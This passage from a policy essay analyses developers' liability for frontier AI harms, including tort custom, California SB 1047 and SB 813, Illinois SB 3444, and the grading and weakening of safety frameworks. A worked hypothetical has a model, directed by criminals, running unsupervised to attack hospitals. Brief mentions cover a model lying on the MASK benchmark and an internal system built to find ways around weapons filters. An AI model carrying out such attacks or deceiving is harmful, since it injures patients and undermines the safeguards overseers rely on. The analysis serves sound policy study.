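A document's date limits what it can prove. Hurwitz and Lu describe a Mississippi ruling, *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself show what was widely known in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), however, a federal appeals court let an injured claimant use a later standard as evidence that a safer design had been feasible. By the same logic, a framework that a rival publishes in 2027 might help show that a safeguard was feasible in 2026, but not that developers considered it necessary at the time.

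### The developer's own framework as an internal rule

The defendant's own framework shows what one company decided to do, which may be more or less than reasonable care requires. Courts usually admit internal rules as evidence but do not treat every breach as negligence. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in a store's garden section. The trial judge told jurors that the store's rules were evidence of the care Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary. Indiana's Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong, because the test is what a reasonable person would do, and a company may choose to require more of its staff.

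A federal court in Michigan took a similar approach in *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a maritime case against an electric utility. Hurwitz and Lu report that the court treated both the utility's internal standards and the industry's electrical safety code as relevant but not binding. The utility's breach of a government permit counted for more, because the permit had legal force. A legislature can similarly make a safety framework count for more by giving it legal force.

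A framework may do a developer more harm as proof of what it knew. A negligence claim generally fails if the harm was unforeseeable, and GovAI observes that companies' acknowledgements of serious misuse tend to show that it was foreseeable. A developer whose framework lists cyberattacks on hospitals among its risks can't easily argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, notes that a court let a negligence claim over Character Technologies' chatbot proceed on the allegation that the developers knew the product's risks.

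A defendant's knowledge also affects the size of an award. Courts reserve punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for especially blameworthy conduct. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally refuse to award them when the defendant complied with applicable standards. A developer that knowingly broke its own rule to meet a release date would be much more exposed to punitive damages.

Companies can usually strengthen a framework after an accident without helping the claimant. Under the federal rules of evidence, and similar rules in most states, a claimant cannot use a precaution adopted after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent. The claimant can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that.

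### A framework as an undertaking

Someone who voluntarily takes on a protective task may have a duty to perform it carefully. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railway had posted a watchman at a road crossing. A passenger in a truck knew about the watchman and took the lack of a warning to mean that the crossing was safe. A train hit the truck, and a federal appeals court held the railway liable. The railway could have stopped using a watchman, but only if it told the travellers who relied on him.

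It is harder to base a duty on a promise to follow an industry policy. Farmers tried this against Syngenta, which had sold genetically modified corn seed in the United States before China approved the corn for import. China then turned away American shipments, and prices fell. The farmers argued, among other things, that Syngenta had undertaken to comply with an industry policy on such launches. Hurwitz and Lu report that a federal court in Kansas rejected this theory in 2017. However, the farmers claimed only lost income, and courts are more willing to find a duty when people have been physically injured.

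The hospital patients probably never read the framework, so they would have a stronger claim if someone else had relied on it to protect them. Suppose the developer had promised to warn hospitals whenever its monitoring detected preparations for an attack, and the hospital had cancelled its own warning service as a result. If the developer then let the monitoring lapse, the patients could argue that the promise had left them worse off than no promise would have. A general commitment to "monitor for misuse" would not support that argument.

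The patients might also sue under product liability law, if a court accepted that an AI model is a product. The court might then bar the developer from mentioning industry standards at all. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court excluded evidence that a scaffold met industry standards, because the case was about whether the scaffold was defective, not whether its maker had been careful. California is more permissive, and in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) its supreme court let jurors consider industry custom for limited purposes, such as judging the feasibility and cost of a safer design.

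### Can a handful of developers have a custom?

Under *Trimarco*, a custom does not have to be universal, but it has to be well enough defined that people in the same business know about it or ought to. Agreement may even be easier in a small trade. Choi sees some reason for optimism because commercial AI developers use fairly similar techniques and few people have the skills and money to join them.

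Whether a custom exists depends largely on how specifically one describes the practice. Every framework in METR's comparison had safeguards for released models, but a third had no conditions for halting development. A developer that released a frontier model with no safeguards would therefore have departed from anything a court might call custom, while one that tested a model for four weeks when a rival took eight probably would not have. Most disputes are likely to be about how much testing was enough or which filter to use, where developers have little common practice.

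The frameworks also don't establish custom by themselves, because they record what companies promise rather than what they do. If twelve developers promised outside testing but half skipped it when rushed, outside testing would not be customary. To prove the actual practice, a claimant would need testimony or internal records from several companies, which competitors would resist providing.

Even where developers' practices match, that may be weak evidence of care. Hurwitz and Lu argue that custom is valuable largely because it reflects accumulated experience, and frontier AI has little of that. Developers' frameworks may also be similar because the companies read each other's documents or answered the same government request. Courts sometimes look at who wrote a standard. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin appeals court noted evidence that the committee behind a voluntary standard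 may not have represented a broad cross-section of interests. Lawyers could raise the same objection to a standard that a few AI companies wrote for themselves.

Even without an industry custom, a careful developer's practice can be evidence against a less careful one, as other tugs' radios were in *The T.J. Hooper*. It shows that the precaution was feasible and that a competent rival thought it worth the cost. Hand's conclusion that the better-equipped tugs were right is harder to apply to AI. Radios were cheap and reliable, and other captains had used them to avoid the same storm, but experts still disagree about how well many AI safeguards work.

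### Do voluntary AI standards already have legal force?

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law". Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They reason that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, so a document that describes reasonable practice can count against a developer that ignores it. They want developers to document their safety work thoroughly, and expect this to reduce careful companies' liability.

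Hurwitz and Lu expect less from industry standards. They examined 107 cases that discussed such standards, in fields from ladders to medical devices, and found that compliance was almost never conclusive and noncompliance was rarely enough by itself. Standards had a stronger effect mainly where a legislature or regulator had given them one. They predict that early AI standards will support expert witnesses and help show which precautions were feasible, but won't define a developer's duty or protect the developer from liability.

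They found the cases for their survey by keyword search, and they caution that the sample is not comprehensive. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the analysis from their outline and case summaries, and Hurwitz revised it. But the central finding is what one would expect from the Restatement and *The T.J. Hooper*, so it doesn't depend on a perfect sample.

Another reason to expect less from the early standards is that they are general. Choi points out that NIST's framework lists broad principles such as safety, fairness and accountability, and leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". An expert could plausibly testify that almost any developer with a risk team had followed it. A company's own framework can be much more specific, but it shows only what that company decided.

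The two sides disagree less than the phrase "legal force" suggests. Kierans and colleagues also write more cautiously of "potential legal weight", and Hurwitz and Lu accept that standards can influence a verdict. They differ mainly over how far a developer can rely on that influence, and on this point Hurwitz and Lu are more convincing. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash, the judge allowed Tesla to cite an engineering standard to show that its driver-assistance system required constant supervision by the driver. In 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. That standard only classifies levels of automation, so the verdict does not test how jurors would treat a real safety standard, but it does show that a defendant can get a standard admitted and still lose.

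Court rulings may also come too late to guide developers. Fathom imagines a juror deciding whether an AI company chose the right tests ten years earlier, and doubts that companies would learn anything from the verdict about what care requires today. This is too pessimistic about rulings on general conduct, such as releasing a model without testing it, but more convincing about rulings on particular techniques. Hand ruled on the tugs four years after the storm, when radios were still the obvious way to get a weather report, but developers may replace a safeguard from 2026 long before a court decides whether it was good enough.

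GovAI notes that most viable claims settle before judgment. For some years, a framework is therefore likely to affect liability mostly in private negotiations, where lawyers on both sides have to guess how a jury would view it.

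## Statutes that tie liability to a published framework

In an ordinary negligence case, jurors can give a developer's framework as much weight as they think it deserves. A legislature can set that weight in advance, and three recent American bills would have done so in different ways. California's SB 1047 made the quality of a developer's safety protocol one factor in judging reasonable care. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 required courts to presume that a developer certified by a private body had taken reasonable care. Illinois's SB 3444 blocked most claims over the worst disasters if the developer had published a protocol and followed it before release.

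None of these rules is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, SB 813 became law in September 2026 only after legislators removed its presumption, and SB 3444 stalled in committee.

### SB 1047: a factor for the court

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, required a developer to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train.

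Before training, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol. It could choose its own tests and safeguards, but within two limits that SB 53 lacks. The protections had to be good enough to meet the duty of reasonable care if they worked as planned. The developer also had to state its commitments precisely enough for an outsider to check whether it had kept them, so a promise of "appropriate" containment would have been too vague.

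The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. In deciding whether it had taken reasonable care, a court would have weighed four considerations, all "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of the protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer followed it;
3. whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
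4. how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk of critical harm.

The third consideration lets a developer cite its rivals' practices, but it leaves the common-law rule on custom intact, because a court could still decide that the rivals had all been careless. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum.

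Anthropic had asked for a clause of this kind. An earlier draft would have let the state sue before any harm occurred if a developer's tests did not give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. In a letter to legislators that July, Anthropic (2024) objected that nobody yet knew the best practices, and admitted that its own policy had proved ambiguous when first applied to a product. It wanted companies to decide what their protocols contained, and the state to act before any harm only if a company had no protocol, failed to implement the one it had, lied about it or created an imminent danger. If a catastrophe then occurred, the quality of the protocol would be a factor in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

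In the letter, Anthropic also explained why a developer should answer for what criminals do with its model. A laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. The argument holds even though the company stood to gain from a rule that compares protocols, since its own was among the most developed.

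After the legislature adopted many of its proposed amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It also said that a law requiring only transparency could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face at most public disapproval. Critics now make a similar complaint about SB 53.

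Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, mainly because of which models it covered. He thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for large models even when they performed basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in a high-risk setting.

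Newsom's message did not criticize the liability rule, although it was the bill's most controversial provision, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the duty of reasonable care but kept the same computing threshold. His stated reasons therefore do little to explain why California abandoned the liability rule.

### SB 813: a presumption for certified developers

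The original version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have given developers stronger protection than a presumption. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the Attorney General would designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Each would submit a plan for auditing developers and certify those that exercised "heightened care" and followed best practice. If a model was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the developer would have a complete defence unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. The defence was not limited to catastrophes or frontier models.

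A developer would lose this protection if its certifier withdrew the certificate, which the certifier would have to do if the model no longer met its requirements. A large enough update would also require a new certificate. The certifier's own designation would expire after three years, and the Attorney General could revoke it sooner if the certifier ignored its own plan, lost its independence, failed to keep up with the technology or had certified a model that caused significant harm. Revoking a designation after an injury would not help the people already hurt, because the defence depended on the certificate at the time of the injury.

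The committee doubted that the certifiers would be independent enough. The bill set no threshold for independence, let certifiers audit their own independence, and barred the Attorney General from changing their plans. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified to certify, and that it was one of them.

By May 2025, a rebuttable presumption had replaced the complete defence, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would presume that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. How much such a presumption protects a developer depends on what a claimant must show to overcome it. Claimants in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption they can rebut with ordinary evidence changes little, except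 that the judge tells jurors about it. If only special kinds of proof will suffice, the presumption can come close to immunity. Texas, for example, presumes that a drug maker is not liable for inadequate warnings if federal regulators approved them, and a patient can overcome this only in a few listed ways, such as showing that the company misled the regulators.

By the summer of 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption either. It proposed a seven-member state commission to write voluntary standards for AI auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI.

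Newsom signed a version without the commission on 9 September. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These auditors may charge the companies they assess, though not on terms that depend on the result, and no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Over about 18 months, the legal protection in SB 813 had weakened from near immunity to a presumption, and then to one factor in the case.

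The Obernolte–Trahan draft in Congress gave private verifiers a larger role. A federal centre would license them, and they would judge both whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. The draft made these audits compulsory, so no liability shield was needed to persuade developers to take part.

### SB 3444: near immunity for following one's own protocol

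State Senator Bill Cunningham filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) as SB 3444 in February 2026. The bill defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

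Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for such a harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and had followed the protocol before release. PPC Land (2026) leaves out the requirement to follow the protocol. The bill did not require the developer to follow it after release. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a released model, but on the bill's wording, a developer that never did the monitoring could keep its protection.

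The publishing rules also had exceptions. They did not apply to a model if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI's Lehane (2025) had asked California for similar recognition in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

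OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, and in April a spokesperson said that the company supported "approaches like this". A month later OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards and had been silent about the shield. That explanation is hard to accept, because the bill required developers to publish protocols and reports only if they wanted the shield. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

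The bill's liability shield did not cover smaller harms or reckless conduct, so Anthropic overstated its reach in calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, was more exact in telling Munis that developers would get "near total protection from liability" for extreme events in return for "a very weak requirement". Anat Lior of Drexel University added that the law typically holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. Whether courts would put AI development in that category is uncertain, but recklessness is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence.

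Cunningham himself said in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief. The last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) is the Senate's return of the bill to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which provides for outside audits.

### One accident under the three bills

Suppose a developer promises in its protocol only to give its model a written test on hacking. The developer runs the test, publishes the result and releases the model. All its rivals also have their models attack a simulated computer network, which costs them $2 million. A criminal gang later tells the developer's model to shut down a chain of hospitals and leaves it to run unsupervised for two days. The attack kills or seriously injures 120 patients. Experts agree that the simulated attack would have revealed the danger and that a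 cheap filter would then have prevented the harm.

Under SB 1047, the developer would probably lose. It followed its protocol, which would count in its favour, but the protocol was poor, rival developers had better ones, and the developer's investigation was superficial. The Attorney General could seek damages and penalties. The patients could bring their own negligence claims, which the bill left in place, using much the same evidence. The developer might blame the gang, but Choi points out that courts have sometimes treated malicious hijacking as foreseeable.

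Under the May 2025 version of SB 813, the result depends first on the certifier. A competent certifier would have refused to certify a developer that relied on a written test, and the developer would lose. If a lenient certifier had approved the developer, the patients would have to persuade jurors that both the developer and the certifier were wrong. They would probably still win, because the missing test was inexpensive and every rival ran it. Under the bill's original version, the certificate would have defeated their claim.

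Under SB 3444 the developer wins, because the patients can show only that it was careless. They have to show that it was reckless, which usually means that it knew of a serious risk and consciously ignored it. If engineers had warned in writing that the model could attack hospitals, the patients might win. They would also do better if fewer of them had been hurt. With 99 victims and less than $1 billion in property damage, the shield would not apply, and the developer would probably lose an ordinary negligence case.

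| | SB 1047 | SB 813, May 2025 version | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helps the developer | A good protocol, faithfully followed | A certificate from a designated private body | A published protocol, followed until release, and a published report |
| Who decides whether the precautions were good enough | The court | The certifier, then the court | The developer, unless it was reckless |
| Likely winner | The state and the patients | The patients, with more difficulty if the developer has a certificate | The developer |

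### The developer chooses its own level of care

The developer in this example avoids liability under SB 3444 because it promised so little. The bill required a protocol to describe tests, thresholds and safeguards but did not require anyone to judge whether they were adequate, so a developer that used a written test got the same protection as one that simulated an attack.

In the earlier example, a developer could spend $20 million on another month of testing and repairs and so avoid $30 million in expected losses. If the developer expects to pay for those losses, it saves money by waiting. With the shield, it saves $20 million by releasing the model at once, and the hospitals and patients bear the extra $30 million. The threat of damages would no longer give it a reason to wait, though concern for its reputation or for the public still might.

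Like SB 53, the shield makes ambitious promises risky, because a developer that broke one before release would lose its protection. Thorough testing carries a similar risk, since recklessness depends on what the developer knew. A company that finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway may be reckless, but one whose tests were too weak to find it can truthfully say it did not know.

### When a safe harbour makes sense

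These problems arise when the developer sets the terms, which a safe harbour need not allow. The best argument for a safe harbour is that it gives developers certainty. Experts can disagree tenfold about the chance that a model will enable a disaster, so a developer cannot know whether a jury will later think its precautions sufficient. It may hold back a useful model, or decide that extra care is pointless if it could lose in court anyway. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argues that voluntary certification offers predictability without heavy regulation, but warns lawmakers to be careful about who does the certifying.

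A safe harbour can also encourage developers to adopt good practices early. A safe-harbour certificate has value immediately, whereas under ordinary negligence law a new precaution helps a developer in court only if an accident happens and the jury finds it persuasive. Ohio has had a safe harbour for cybersecurity since 2018. A business there has a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised outside framework, such as NIST's. When the framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

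The incentive works only if developers face substantial liability without the certificate. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million in damages on average, and certification would cut that to $15 million. It has reason to spend up to $25 million to meet the certifier's standard. If victims rarely win and the developer expects to pay only $4 million, it will not spend more than that on a certificate. Legislators who want developers to meet a demanding standard therefore have to keep ordinary liability strong for developers that don't meet it.

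Someone other than the developer also has to set the standard, check what the company did and withdraw the protection when a model or the technology changes. If certifiers compete for developers' fees, a developer can pick the most lenient, so a certifier needs to know it could lose its designation for approving a dangerous model. SB 813's first version had that safeguard, but a complete defence was too generous when the certifiers were untested. A presumption that ordinary evidence can overcome is safer, because a jury can still correct a certifier's mistake.

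Even a good certifier will sometimes approve a model that hurts people, and a strong liability shield would leave those people to bear the loss. American law provides compensation for nuclear accidents through insurance pools funded by the industry, which paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to PPC Land. Weil warns against copying only the financial part of that system, because nuclear plants must also meet detailed safety rules, and there is no comparable agreement yet on what AI regulation should require. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggests starting with compulsory insurance for AI companies, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are.

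## How standards written by the regulated firm become weak

A developer can comply with a legally binding framework by doing everything it promised, or by promising only what it would have done anyway. Modest promises are easier to keep, and SB 53 does little to discourage them, so a company can comply fully with a framework that protects hardly anyone.

### How much the frameworks promise

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published the most detailed grading of the frameworks in December 2025 and have since revised it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they compared 12 frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Their 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. One criterion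 is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

The researchers scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for exemplary treatment. Definite commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

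Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 and the Emirati company G42 at 24. Cohere scored lowest, at 8. The benchmark is an ideal that older industries took decades to develop, so these scores look worse than they are. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18.

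The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing provisions would score 75 per cent and the median is 20. Banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies can't claim they don't know how to set them up. In risk analysis the best provisions would score only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

The scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct. They also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is, so a company can score well for defining a threshold that is far too high. AI Lab Watch, which rates a broader range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while SaferAI gave them 20 and 21 per cent. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The study graded the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February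 2026.

### Vague wording

A vague promise is easy to make because the company can later argue that whatever it did was enough. For example, OpenAI's first framework set a threshold at "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and Pistillo notes that observers could reasonably differ over what that means. None of the 12 companies scored above 10 per cent for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

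Companies can also make a clear promise vaguer or drop it. In a February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. In the version it adopted that August, xAI wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement and dropped the commitment to outside testing.

Companies reply that a precise rule can still be wrong. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous in practice than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial ended.

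Scientific uncertainty is a good defence of loosely worded capability thresholds, but not of loosely worded procedures. Even when the science is uncertain, a company can state who makes the final decision, how long outside testers get with a model, and what it will publish.

Pistillo wants standards bodies to do part of the drafting instead of the companies. They would list the "precursory capabilities" that a model needs before it can do something dangerous, so that every developer tests for the same things. Under British government guidance, several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold, which is a useful check on the resulting standards.

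### Thresholds that never bind

Even a precise threshold is useless if the company sets it where models will not reach it, or will reach it too late. In February 2025, Google DeepMind placed one of its thresholds at a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development" to well above the 2020–2024 rate, and gave a doubling as an example. That September it revised its thresholds, and its announcement described them as "sharpened", according to Zhu. The revision replaced the example and dates with "historical rates", which removed the only number. It also shortened "can or has been used" to "has been used", so the threshold applied only after the acceleration had happened.

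Meta's 2025 framework covered a model only if it "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another company had an equally dangerous model, Meta's would not uniquely enable the scenario, so the framework would not cover it.

Anthropic has said that when it could not see how to meet the safeguards it had sketched for future models, it considered defining them "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve". It decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy and removed the commitments instead.

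A high threshold is sometimes right. If a threshold is so low that every model crosses it, staff will start to treat crossing it as a formality, and users will lose help with harmless work. The fact that no model has crossed a threshold yet does not show that it is too high. The company should have to explain, before it sees any test results, why the danger becomes unacceptable at that point and why the planned safeguards would be enough. SaferAI graded companies on this, and none scored above 50 per cent. Half scored 10 per cent or less.

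### Amending a promise when it starts to hurt

A promise about future models places no burden on a company until a model approaches the threshold at which the promise applies. The company then learns how burdensome keeping it will be, and can still change its terms.

Zhu tracked individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. The companies weakened, removed or moved to another document 75 per cent of the existing commitments that they changed in substance. The share falls to 48 per cent when 173 new commitments are included. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies did not clearly identify 70 per cent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. The exact figures are uncertain because Claude models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks, and no second person coded the changes. The overall pattern held when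 Zhu used different models.

The companies' own words, which Zhu reproduces, show the kinds of change involved:

| Developer | Before | After | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | Will "pause the scaling" or delay release if safety procedures fall behind | Will "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it can't apply the required safeguards at once | None found for this change |
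| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Will "continue to enable external research and government access" | May use outside evaluators | None found for this change |
| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Listed in its change log |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | Discusses improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | To "align with regulatory obligations" |
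| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | A model must lie less than half the time on the MASK benchmark | A judgment about whether each risk is acceptable | None found |

xAI dropped its limit after releasing a coding model that exceeded it. Unless it published a justification that Zhu missed, the omission looks like a breach of SB 53.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that those safeguards had to meet. The standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The timing suggests that the company had found threats it could not yet defend against, though it did publish a marked-up copy showing the change.

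The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic had previously promised, in a passage that Zhu quotes, to pause training if a new model became as capable as one that needed stricter security and that security was not ready. In the new version, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one able to compress two years of AI progress into one, in only two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show the risk is contained, in which case it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

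Anthropic gave an unusually full explanation. It cited the ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. On the last point, it quoted a RAND report that found security against the most capable states "currently not possible". But Zhu found that Anthropic had also silently dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

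Anthropic has replaced its old promises with risk reports, published every three to six months, and public goals that are not binding. One goal was to build a system that could find ways around the company's weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that goals without penalties can work, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

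Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments, but conceded that it was easy to get the opposite impression. The reply answers the charge of bad faith, but it also shows why such a policy makes a poor legal standard, since the company could withdraw a promise just when it would have made a difference.

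Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Two days later, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current. The company was therefore being more careful than it had promised, but it could also end the pause without breaking a promise.

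Anthropic has continued to make amendments even where its commitments have legal force. Its separate compliance framework dates from December 2025, and by the end of July 2026 the company had revised the framework's risk tiers three times. Zhu found that it had removed the earlier texts from its website, so readers could not check its list of changes against them. He proposes requiring developers to list every commitment they change and say whether it became stronger or weaker. This would show when a developer had weakened a commitment, but would not prevent it from doing so. A law could go further by applying the old version to any model already in training when the company makes the change.

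### Matching the least careful rival

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to allow itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI would confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

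Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 also allowed for comparisons with competitors. Suppose three developers promise eight, eight and six weeks of testing, a fourth promises two, and the first three may relax their rules in response to the fourth. All three could cut their testing to three weeks without breaking a promise and still be more careful than the fourth. If the fourth then cut its testing to one week, the others could follow again.

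The argument for these clauses is partly sound. If criminals can get an equally capable model without safeguards elsewhere, one company's safeguards will protect few people and may drive customers away. An Anthropic executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But a second unguarded model still adds to the danger, because it may be cheaper or easier to use than the first, and the company that released the first might still fix or withdraw it.

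Anthropic's current policy includes some protection against weakening standards. If comparisons with rivals play a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company must publish its analysis and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also promises a serious effort to match any competitor that introduces a much better safeguard at similar or lower cost. This could raise standards, but the company will not necessarily delay a model to match the safeguard.

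No company can solve this problem by writing a better standard, because each is responding to what the others do. A legal minimum can solve it for the companies it covers, but it cannot bind a developer abroad that releases a model for anyone to download.

### Punishing the firm that promised most

A simple model shows how companies might respond to a law that punishes only broken promises. Suppose a developer chooses *s*, the number of weeks of testing it promises before each release, and *a*, the number it attempts. For its own reasons, it would always test for at least two weeks. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars:

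- A promise of *s* weeks improves the company's reputation by 8*s* − *s*²/2. Each extra week adds less than the one before, and beyond eight weeks there is nothing to gain.
- Attempting *a* weeks costs (*a* − 2)²/2 in delay.
- Each promised week that the company misses costs it *K* on average. This combines the fine and any other losses with the chance of being caught.
- One attempted week in five fails because of an honest mistake, such as unusable results from a contractor, and there is no time to repeat it.

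The company therefore misses *s* − 0.8*a* of the weeks it promised, and it chooses *s* and *a* to maximise:

8*s* − *s*²/2 − (*a* − 2)²/2 − *K*(*s* − 0.8*a*)

where *a* lies between 2 and *s*. For small penalties, the solution is *s* = 8 − *K* and *a* = 2 + 0.8*K*, so the promise falls and the testing rises. They meet when *K* is about 3.3. Above that, the company attempts everything it promises, and both equal 5 − 0.1*K*.

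| Expected penalty per missed week | Weeks promised | Weeks attempted | Weeks attempted if the law requires at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| $2 million | 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| $3.3 million | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| $10 million | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $20 million | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| $30 million | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A company that promises less may still test more. As the penalty rises from zero to $3.3 million, the company promises much less but more than doubles its testing, because it stops making promises it doesn't intend to keep. Above $3.3 million, larger penalties reduce testing. The company already attempts everything it promised, so a larger penalty only makes honest mistakes more expensive, and the company avoids them by promising less. At $30 million, it tests no more than it would without any law.

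A legal minimum stops that decline, because a company that must test for four weeks anyway saves nothing by promising two. But the penalty for missing the minimum must be large enough to deter violations. At $2 million per missed week, the company would rather break the law than test for the full four weeks.

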